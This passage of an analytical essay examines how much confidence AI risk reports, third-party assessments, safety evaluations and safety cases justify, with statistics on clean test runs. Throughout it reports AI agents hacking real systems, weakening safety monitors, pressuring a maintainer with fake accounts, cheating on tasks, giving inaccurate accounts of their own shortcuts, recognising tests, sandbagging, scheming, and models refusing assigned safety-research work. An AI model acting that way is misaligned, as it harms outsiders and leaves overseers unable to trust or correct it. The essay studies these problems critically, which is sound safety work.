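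Anthropic's staff also said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That is different from the factor of 2, which refers to overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the difference. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as better algorithms, so to double overall progress, researchers would have to improve algorithms two to three times as fast. They also need computing power to test their ideas. If that matters about as much as their labour, they would have to work four to nine times as fast. Good ideas also get harder to find, which might raise the figure to about 10. Cotra stresses that this is very uncertain, but it means that the gap between 12 and 2 can't be treated as a measure of overconfidence.

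The August report also disclosed a clearer mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed. It retroactively revised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though still to no higher than "low".

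In this case, people relied on a safeguard that was partly switched off, and they didn't find out for eleven months. This fits the prediction about rare outcomes, because a missing filter causes no obvious trouble until somebody tries to misuse the model. But it is one case, and a company without a framework might have taken longer to notice or never told anyone. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had expected mistakes at least as bad and was moderately reassured that Anthropic had disclosed so much, so at least one reader was responding to the contents of the disclosure.

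### What outside assessors can see and publish

METR staff spent eleven weeks on the November assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work. They did not ask to try its unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests for information.

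METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could tell readers about the redactions and which conclusions they affected. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

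These terms were still better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but did not, and it redacted nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had redactions, but they mostly did not affect its conclusions.

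OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In mid-November 2026 it announced agreements with four outside groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, to work inside the company as embedded assessors. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

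More access should make assessors' judgements more accurate. Readers gain less because they cannot see the evidence and have to decide how much to trust the assessor. That is hard to judge from METR's record. Mowshowitz was surprised that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, which could mean that METR forecasts poorly or that it changes its mind when the evidence changes.

### Incidents without earlier estimates

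Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent broke into an Australian portal for Medicare data. Later that month, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation.

These incidents are good evidence that OpenAI's controls sometimes fail, but they don't show that its framework had made anyone too confident. To judge whether OpenAI's staff were overconfident, we would need to know how many such cases they had expected by then. An estimate of about 20 would have been well calibrated, while an estimate of two would have been far too confident. Even overconfident estimates would not show that the framework was to blame, because the same people might have been just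 as confident without it.

The number of disclosed incidents also depends on how hard a company looks for them and how much it publishes. A company that kept its failures secret would look safer than OpenAI. Staff can rate the risk of catastrophe as low while expecting many smaller failures, so an incident with minor effects may not contradict their rating.

### Committing companies to action

A framework can be useful even if it doesn't improve anyone's risk estimates. It is also meant to commit a company to act before money and competition make acting harder, and to let outsiders check whether the company follows through. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. If Anthropic had not published a threshold, METR could not have argued in November that the company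 had plausibly crossed it.

Written rules have also led Anthropic to admit lapses. After the policy's first year, it acknowledged that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. Anthropic must also now obtain a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on models that meet the research threshold.

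This is a good reason to have frameworks, but only if companies keep their commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do regardless of competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay development as needed if it is clearly ahead of every competitor and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

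Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the rewritten policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Those people may have judged the dangers of AI accurately but been overconfident about what Anthropic would do. That mistake is easier to measure than a wrong estimate of a rare catastrophe, because anyone can list a company's promises and count how many it kept. An outside reviewer already does part of this each year by checking whether Anthropic kept its main procedural commitments.

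## What does a passed set of AI safety evaluations justify believing?

Outside reviewers can check whether a company ran its evaluations on time, but somebody still has to decide what the results mean. An evaluation suite works much like a checklist. Evaluators write a list of tasks, run the model on each one, often several times, and compare its behavior with a rule for passing. In one test, they might ask for help with a nerve agent and count a refusal as a pass. In another, they might give the model a programming task and count cheating as a failure.

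Readers of the results want to know how the model will behave when millions of people use it. A pass can mislead them if the suite leaves out important uses, if the testers didn't try hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, if the model behaved well because it recognised the test, or if the graders missed some failures. Even a suite with none of these problems supports less than many readers might think, because failures too rare to appear in the tests could still occur in widespread use.

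### Three hundred clean runs

Suppose a tester runs a model 300 times, independently and on tasks typical of real use, and it never fails. A model that fails 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing every run, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. When there are no failures, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of runs. If people use the model a million times a day, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures a day. The test result is consistent with that many failures, but the true rate may be far lower.

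| True failure rate | Failures a day in a million uses | Chance of 300 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 50,000 | about 1 in 5 million |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 99.97% |

The clean result makes frequent failures very unlikely, but it is only weak evidence against rare ones. A reader who starts out thinking that rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million are equally likely should be only 57% sure of the lower rate after 300 clean runs. The tester would need about three million clean runs to bring the upper bound down to one failure a day. The remaining uncertainty matters a great deal if the failure is useful help with a weapon, though it may not if the failure is a rude reply.

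Real test runs are seldom independent. Authors often write one scenario, vary the wording and run each version several times. A model that behaves well on one version will probably behave well on the others, so the later runs add little information. Survey statisticians have a rough formula for this. If *n* runs come in groups of *m*, and any two runs in a group have a correlation *ρ*, then

effective number of independent runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

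If an evaluation runs ten scenarios 30 times each, and runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs provide about as much evidence as 19 independent runs. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 14%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent runs would give. Readers can't see this difference if a report gives only the total number of runs.

### Right once and right every time

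A high average score can also hide unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

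Part of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time on each of four independent answers will get all four right only 89% of the time. The questions were also harder for models than a random sample of easy questions, because the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once. So the scores do not show how often models fail on everyday questions.

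Whether a model passes can depend heavily on the rule for passing. In a group of 12 models, every one scored at least 98.5% when occasional success was enough, but one scored only 18.6% when it had to succeed consistently. The right rule depends on the purpose of the test. A developer looking for dangerous abilities should care about the best a model can do, since even one working weapon design in four attempts is dangerous, while a developer testing safeguards should care about the worst. Kelly and colleagues did not test safety, but a safeguard that works 97% of the time on each request has the same problem when an attacker can ask again in different words.

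### What the suite leaves out

A clean result applies only to uses that resemble the tests. If a model is used a million times a day and 5% of those uses resemble nothing in the suite, the result gives no direct evidence about 50,000 of them. Test authors cannot easily estimate that share, because they would have to know about the uses they failed to think of.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring how well AI agents could hack into simulated networks when it found a behaviour it had not been testing for. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models 122 times in total, and in ten of those runs an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Nine of the ten runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting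 incident* (2026) notes. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI discovered this because its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, not through anything the test was designed to score. It had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved.

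The conditions were unusual, so nine runs in 43 is not an estimate of how often the model would do this for ordinary customers. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

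A model can also change after it passes a suite of evaluations. In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) points out that organisations validate an AI system once and then assume it stays reliable, although every update may change it. Kinne founded a company that offers a method for detecting such changes, and so has an interest in the argument. But the concern is reasonable, and organisations can address it by repeating their tests after each update.

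Results from one suite can still be informative, especially when models differ widely. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests that includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using. Some of the figures below come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

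| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A good score on this test is some evidence of safety, because bad models clearly can fail it. The table helps a buyer choose between the models at the top and those at the bottom, although the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% probably means nothing. But each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. An agent that cheated one time in five in a single scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%, and a company whose work resembled that scenario would see much more cheating than the score suggests.

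Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, deliberately or by accident. This is a reason to trust the scores more, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how well the scenarios cover the uses they care about.

### How hard the testers tried

Testers have to work to find out what a model can do, which people in the field call elicitation. To test for dangerous abilities, they need to give the model good tools, clear instructions and enough time, and to test safeguards, they need to attack them with skill and persistence. Weak testing produces more passes, so a reader who doesn't know how hard the testers tried can't tell whether a model passed because it is safe or because the tests were weak.

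Public competitions give an idea of how much effort it can take to make a model misbehave. Gray Swan (2025) ran one with AISI in which people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, or about once in every 29 attempts. In a November 2026 competition, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of 24 models to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a tester who made 300 attempts on that model would have about a 41% chance of finding no failures. Real attackers may succeed more often, since they can reuse a weakness once they find it.

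A model can also pass a safety evaluation by refusing the task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused the work. A refusal is poor evidence about what a model would do if it accepted the work.

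### When the model recognises the test

After the July incident, AISI wanted to know whether other models would behave like Mythos 5. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models on each of them two to five times. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and read the models' written reasoning to see why they had stopped short in the other runs.

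| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | harmful or outside the task |
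| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Claude Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 runs, the same result as in the worked example. Each of 100 scenarios was run three times, so the upper bound on the model's failure rate is between 1% and 3%, depending on how similar the repeats were. That bound applies only to situations like the simulated ones, and only if the model behaves the same way outside a test.

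Järviniemi and colleagues doubt that assumption. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). The newer Claude models mentioned this much more often, so their better results could come from better training, from recognising the test, or both. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

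If a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well when it does, only 60 of its 300 clean runs provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 1% to about 5%. If it recognises every test, even a million clean runs would provide no such evidence. Testers can't solve this by excluding the runs in which the model mentions a test, because it may recognise one without writing that down. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time, though it had raised the idea itself in only 2% of runs.

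Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. Its attacks may have depended on the setting appearing harmless, in which case its 32% attack rate overstates how often it would attack real people. But in the July incident, Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing them as part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that the setting is simulated.

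GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in 500 runs, but it mostly gave practical obstacles as the reason, so it might behave worse where an attack was easier. It also sometimes developed and tested attacks on outsiders without sending them, so whether it passed depends on whether the testers count that as a failure.

### Who marks the answers?

Agents produce far more text than people can read, so testers often use another AI model as a judge. In a July 2026 study, UK AISI used one to look for cheating in cybersecurity tests. It adjusted the judge to raise fewer false alarms, and used cases people had found by hand to estimate how many the judge missed. Because the judge might still miss some, AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its review tool found, but also warns that there may be others.

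Checking only the failures that a judge reports removes false alarms but doesn't find the failures it missed. If a judge catches a random 60% of failures and finds none in 300 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.7%, compared with 1% if it caught every failure. If it always misses a certain kind of failure, no number of clean runs can put an upper bound on the rate of that kind. This is a risk when the judge relies on the tested model's own reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in an earlier incident because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

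A test that only asks a model about right and wrong can be even more misleading. AISI's researchers replayed the July incident in a simulator and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With enough of this information, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. It would have passed a test made up of such questions, yet it carried on with the attack in all 25 replays that included all 16 pieces. Most of the other models tested showed a similar mismatch, though its size depended on how the question was worded.

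Models' accounts of their own past actions are also unreliable. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in AISI's July study took forbidden shortcuts and, when asked afterwards, called those shortcuts wrong less than half the time.

One way to avoid relying on the judge is to design tasks so that a program can recognise cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in computing tasks and automatically checks whether the agent used them. The check should be reliable for the planted loopholes, but an agent may find one that nobody planted.

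Testers can also miss problems by not searching where they are. After Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests, Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 records of test runs and disclosed three cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of records containing a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The second search deserves much more confidence than the first, mainly because it covered more records and found all four known cases again.

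### Evaluations that raised the alarm

Defenders of evaluations can fairly reply that evaluations often make people less confident. When AISI discovered the July incident, it stopped all related tests within an hour and cut off internal access to its most capable models. It now requires testers to justify internet access each time. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because its tests could not rule out that the model would significantly help people make weapons. OpenAI's conclusion about Astra's hacking ability, mentioned earlier, is another example.

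These cases are good evidence that evaluations do more than reassure. They also show why a failure usually justifies a bigger change in belief than a pass, since a single run in which a model attacks a stranger proves that it can happen, while a single run without an attack proves very little. But how much to trust a pass depends, as with audits, on how often the suite passes dangerous models. Counting failed evaluations can't establish that rate, because the count leaves out the dangerous models that passed.

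Readers could weigh a pass better if evaluators published more about how they ran the tests. *Audit Cards* (2025) finds current reports on AI audits incomplete and inconsistent, and proposes a checklist of what they should include. A claim of "no failures in 300 runs" would be more useful with the number of separate scenarios, the testers' time and tools, the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test, and the share of known failures that the judge caught. Anyone using the result as evidence in a safety case would need the same details.

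An audit card is also a structured procedure, so it could make a weak evaluation look thorough. Researchers could test this by showing people the same results with and without a card and asking them to estimate the probability that the model will fail in use. The evaluations described here measured what models did, not how much confidence readers drew from the results.

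## Do AI safety cases justify the confidence they express?

A developer who writes a safety case must reason from test results, such as 300 clean runs, to a conclusion about how a model will behave in use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual format. The top level is a claim, a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot help a novice break into a company's network". The bottom level is evidence, such as test scores. An argument is the reasoning that links the two, often through smaller claims.

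This example is an inability argument, because its conclusion is that the model lacks a dangerous ability. A developer whose model has the ability must argue instead that safeguards control the model, or that the model can be trusted not to misuse the ability.

### A model that cannot hack

Suppose testers give a model 50 hacking tasks, and it scores no better than an apprentice in computer security. To conclude that it cannot help a novice break into a real network, the developer needs four claims to be true:

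1. A model that could give such help would beat an apprentice on these tasks.
2. This model did not beat an apprentice.
3. The testers drew out the best the model can do.
4. Nobody will make the model much more capable after its release, for example by giving it better tools.

The scores directly support only the second claim. The others depend largely on judgement, and a critic can raise defeaters against any of them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a report that a novice has already used the model to break into a network. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as a software fault that cut off the model's tools during half the tasks. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports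 the claim, even if the evidence is sound. For example, if all 50 tasks involved outdated software, a low score would be weak evidence about modern networks.

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the probability that each of eight defeaters, or reasons for doubt, applied to a published template for a safety argument about hacking. They asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play different experts and revise their estimates after seeing the group's answers. For seven of the eight defeaters, the panel's estimates ranged from 62% to 73%. One of the seven was the doubt that a developer would really shut down a profitable model. It is not surprising that many doubts remained open, because the template was only a sketch.

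Ten repeat runs gave similar answers, which Barrett and colleagues treat as evidence for the method. But copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The panel was better calibrated than the forecasting site Metaculus on 100 questions with known outcomes, but nobody scored it on doubts about safety cases.

### Ten claims at 95%

If the developer is 95% sure of each of the four claims, and the claims are independent, she should be only 81% sure that all four are true. With ten such claims, the figure falls to 60%.

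However, the claims may not be independent. She gives each of the ten a 5% chance of being false. If no two could be false together, the chance that at least one is false would be 50%, so she could be only 50% sure of the conclusion. If one hidden fault would make all ten false, and nothing else could make any of them false, she could be 95% sure. Without knowing how the claims depend on each other, she can say only that her confidence should be between 50% and 95%. To be 95% sure of the conclusion with ten independent claims, she would have to be about 99.5% sure of each.

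Barrett and colleagues worked through such a calculation using Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety-critical systems in general. Its users first check that the argument is logically sound and the evidence strong enough, then search for defeaters. Until they have resolved a defeater or accepted it as a minor remaining risk, they must treat every claim above it, including the top one, as unsupported. They consider probabilities only after completing these steps.

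The method also includes checking how much the evidence changed anyone's belief. If engineers were 94% sure of a claim before the tests and 95% sure afterwards, nearly all their confidence came from what they already believed, as it did with the Nimrod.

In an example with invented probabilities, Barrett and colleagues consider the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. Three steps have to work, and each has its own evidence and a side-claim, a condition the inference depends on. One side-claim is that a drill of the emergency shutdown resembled a real emergency.

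| Step | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revise the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Take the model offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

Multiplying the three products gives 22%. A side-claim that no time is lost between steps, held with 80% confidence, lowers the result to 17%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead. They total 150 percentage points, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero. To reach 95% by either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven inputs, and this argument is only a small part of a full safety case.

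### Which formula?

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because both give very low figures for almost any large argument. A more thorough safety case can score lower just because it spells out more steps. Bloomfield and Rushby now choose a formula according to how the claims support the conclusion. The table shows their results for three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

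| How the claims support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All are needed, and their dependence is unknown (worst case) | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | 61% |
| All are needed, and each is likelier if the earlier ones are true | 76% |
| Each covers an equal share of the risk | 85% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, but the strongest covers everything the others do | 90% |
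| Each supports the whole conclusion independently | 99.7% |

The same three numbers can therefore justify confidence just above 50% or close to 100%, depending on the row. Choosing the row is a judgement that readers cannot check from the final percentage alone. In the shutdown example, each step depends on the one before, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplying was correct.

The last row is tempting for AI developers because they can often run several sets of tests. Suppose a model needs two abilities to do serious harm, and a developer is 90% sure that it lacks each one. If the two doubts are independent, there is a 1% chance that it has both. But the model could have both abilities and deliberately underperform on both sets of tests, which researchers call sandbagging. If that possibility accounts for half of each 10% doubt, the chance that the model has both abilities is about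 5%. More tests of the same kind would not lower that chance much.

Even 95% confidence in an argument may leave a large risk. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this, where *p* is the probability that the argument is right:

overall risk = *p* × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − *p*) × (risk without the argument)

Suppose a safety case concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million. A reader is 95% confident in the argument and would put the chance at one in 1,000 if the argument were wrong. Her overall estimate is then about one in 20,000, and nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

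### Implausible results

Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, doubt that anyone should rely on such confidence figures. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), which became a 2017 article in *Safety Science*, they examined twelve proposed techniques by varying the inputs to the inventors' own examples. Nine techniques produced an implausible result in at least one case. The other three had no worked example that suited the test.

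Graydon and Holloway examined an example argument that a system was safe because engineers had eliminated every hazard on a list. When they lowered confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. Someone almost certain that the engineers had missed a hazard would therefore still be quite sure that the system was safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer this example well. They reply that their method avoids this mistake because it multiplies by confidence in the list, so the result would fall to almost zero. They add that assessors would have rejected the argument as unsound before calculating anything.

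Bloomfield and Rushby have a weaker answer to another objection, that splitting up part of an argument can raise the average confidence in it. If an assessor is 95% confident in one part of an argument and 50% confident in the other, the average is 72.5%. If she splits the stronger part into ten pieces and is still 95% confident in each, the average rises to 90.9%, although nothing about the system has changed. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, because she should be less sure of each smaller piece. Weighting each piece by its share of the risk would keep the average at 72.5%, but for a new AI model those shares are mostly guesses.

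Graydon and Holloway accept that the techniques might work well on average, but object that the inventors illustrated them with examples instead of testing them. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model can do severe harm by scheming only if it is as stealthy as the best humans and has situational awareness, or knowledge of its own circumstances. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

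Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers, from SaferAI, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and City St George's, University of London, each spent about a day a week on it for three months and had only limited contact with DeepMind. They praised DeepMind's paper for being unusually open about its reasoning and its possible defeaters, but found that it lacked much of what they needed.

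| What the reviewers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| A definition of severe harm | Examples, but no threshold |
| A description of the system | No clear statement of whether it included tools and long-term memory |
| The place of use | "Internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| An analysis of hazards | Three kinds of sabotage, without structured ratings of likelihood or severity |
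| A period of validity | Successor models within four months, without measurable conditions for ending it sooner |
| Reasons for accepting the remaining doubts | A list of defeaters, but no explanation of why the risks were acceptable |

The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. DeepMind's abstract called the models "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, but the claim at the top of its diagram omitted that qualification and said the model "could not" cause it.

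The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify deployment. They listed plausible objections, chose the most promising and developed each with its own claims and evidence. In the first, they argued that DeepMind relied too much on its tests, because it had not ruled out sandbagging and the stealth tests provided less independent evidence than one would expect from their number. In the second, on human oversight, they objected to DeepMind's comparison of the model with an employee, because a model can work faster than people can check its work and many copies can make the same mistake. In the third, they argued that testing a product is never enough without evidence about the organisation and process that made it.

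The reviewers cited two accidents, neither involving concealment, to challenge the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. The CrowdStrike case is a good counterexample, since a misaligned model with similar access might do as much damage with one change. However, Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

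The reviewers judged the document by the standards of a safety case that supports a deployment decision, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or had meant it as research. A research paper need not contain a full hazard analysis, although the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the document, so it was not purely academic. DeepMind may also have had internal documents that the reviewers never saw. The review therefore shows that the published argument could not justify deployment by itself, not that DeepMind's decision was wrong or that its staff were overconfident.

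The review also doesn't show how much the structured method contributed. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, and Barrett had led the earlier paper that applied it, so both had reason to think well of it. At the start, each reviewer read the safety case and noted doubts without following a set procedure. Their combined notes already contained many of the later findings, although the team had studied the method the week before. The notes also contained a few significant points that the structured review never developed. One was that DeepMind had asked whether the model could scheme, but not how likely it was to try.

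### Borrowing from older industries

The third counter-case reflects a wider complaint about AI safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that AI developers have borrowed the name but left out much of the practice. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start a safety case early in development and maintain it until the system is retired. They identify hazards first and change the design to reduce them. AI developers mostly use safety cases to argue, after training, that tests have found nothing alarming.

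Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. Engineers test engines against bird strikes, but an airliner is safe mainly because of decisions they made throughout its design. The equivalent for AI might be to change a model's training so that the model learns less about weapons, and to record why that should reduce the risk. This record would give a safety case evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a test.

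The advice is sensible, but AI developers will find it harder to follow. Lee and colleagues point out that engineers design an aircraft to a specification, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A company that builds on another firm's model may not control when that model changes. Older industries are also an uncertain guide to how much confidence a safety case deserves, because researchers have hardly tested whether safety cases work in those industries.

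### Keeping a record of doubts

A safety case can list a doubt without anyone remembering who raised it or why others dismissed it. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form to prevent this. Drawing on 46 papers, they list 16 things to record about each doubt, or "defeater", including who found it and how, which version of the system it applies to, how serious it is, what would reopen the question, and what risk remains after any fix. The card also records the argument between critics and the safety case's writers, including objections the writers rejected.

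Gohar and colleagues designed the cards for systems such as drones, not for frontier AI. In one example, the claim is that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater is that the wind may be rougher higher up. They tried the cards in two case studies but left user studies for later, so it is unknown whether the cards help reviewers find more flaws or judge those flaws better.

A form like this might have kept the DeepMind reviewers' early points from being lost. It would also show later readers whether the authors had answered an objection or merely declared it unimportant. But a record of doubts helps only if people act on it. Under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves the top claim unsupported. If the people in charge had enforced that rule, it would have barred anyone from relying on the Nimrod's safety case while its hazards remained open.

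### Advocacy and exposure

Critics of safety cases worry that the format fixes the conclusion in advance. An author who starts from "this model is safe" and looks for support may become surer of it without learning anything. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt similarly thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk, though they agree that safety cases can become a rubber stamp.

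Barrett and colleagues accept that people who write safety cases will be biased and suggest using the bias. Developers would act like defence lawyers and make the best case they can, while internal and outside critics would act as prosecutors. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One participant said the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

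The comparison with a court assumes that both sides can see the evidence. DeepMind's reviewers had the published documents and about four months of one person's time in total. Listing objections may not correct an author's bias either. Experiments by Hu and Simmons suggest that weak objections can leave the author more confident.

Defenders reply that a safety case exposes weak steps that are easy to miss in ordinary prose, and the DeepMind review supports them. One premise of DeepMind's safety case was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the evidence listed for it was "threat modelling and examples". Because the premise and its evidence were labelled, the reviewers knew what to look for. They found a short paragraph comparing the model with human employees, and no worked examples. Readers could easily have missed the assumption in a long report without that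 structure.

Both sides can be right, because the format may do little to correct an author who already believes the conclusion but still make her mistakes easier for others to find. On this evidence, a safety case deserves more confidence after a capable critic has looked for flaws in it and the author has answered the objections. Until then, a reader has little reason to be more confident than the underlying tests justify.

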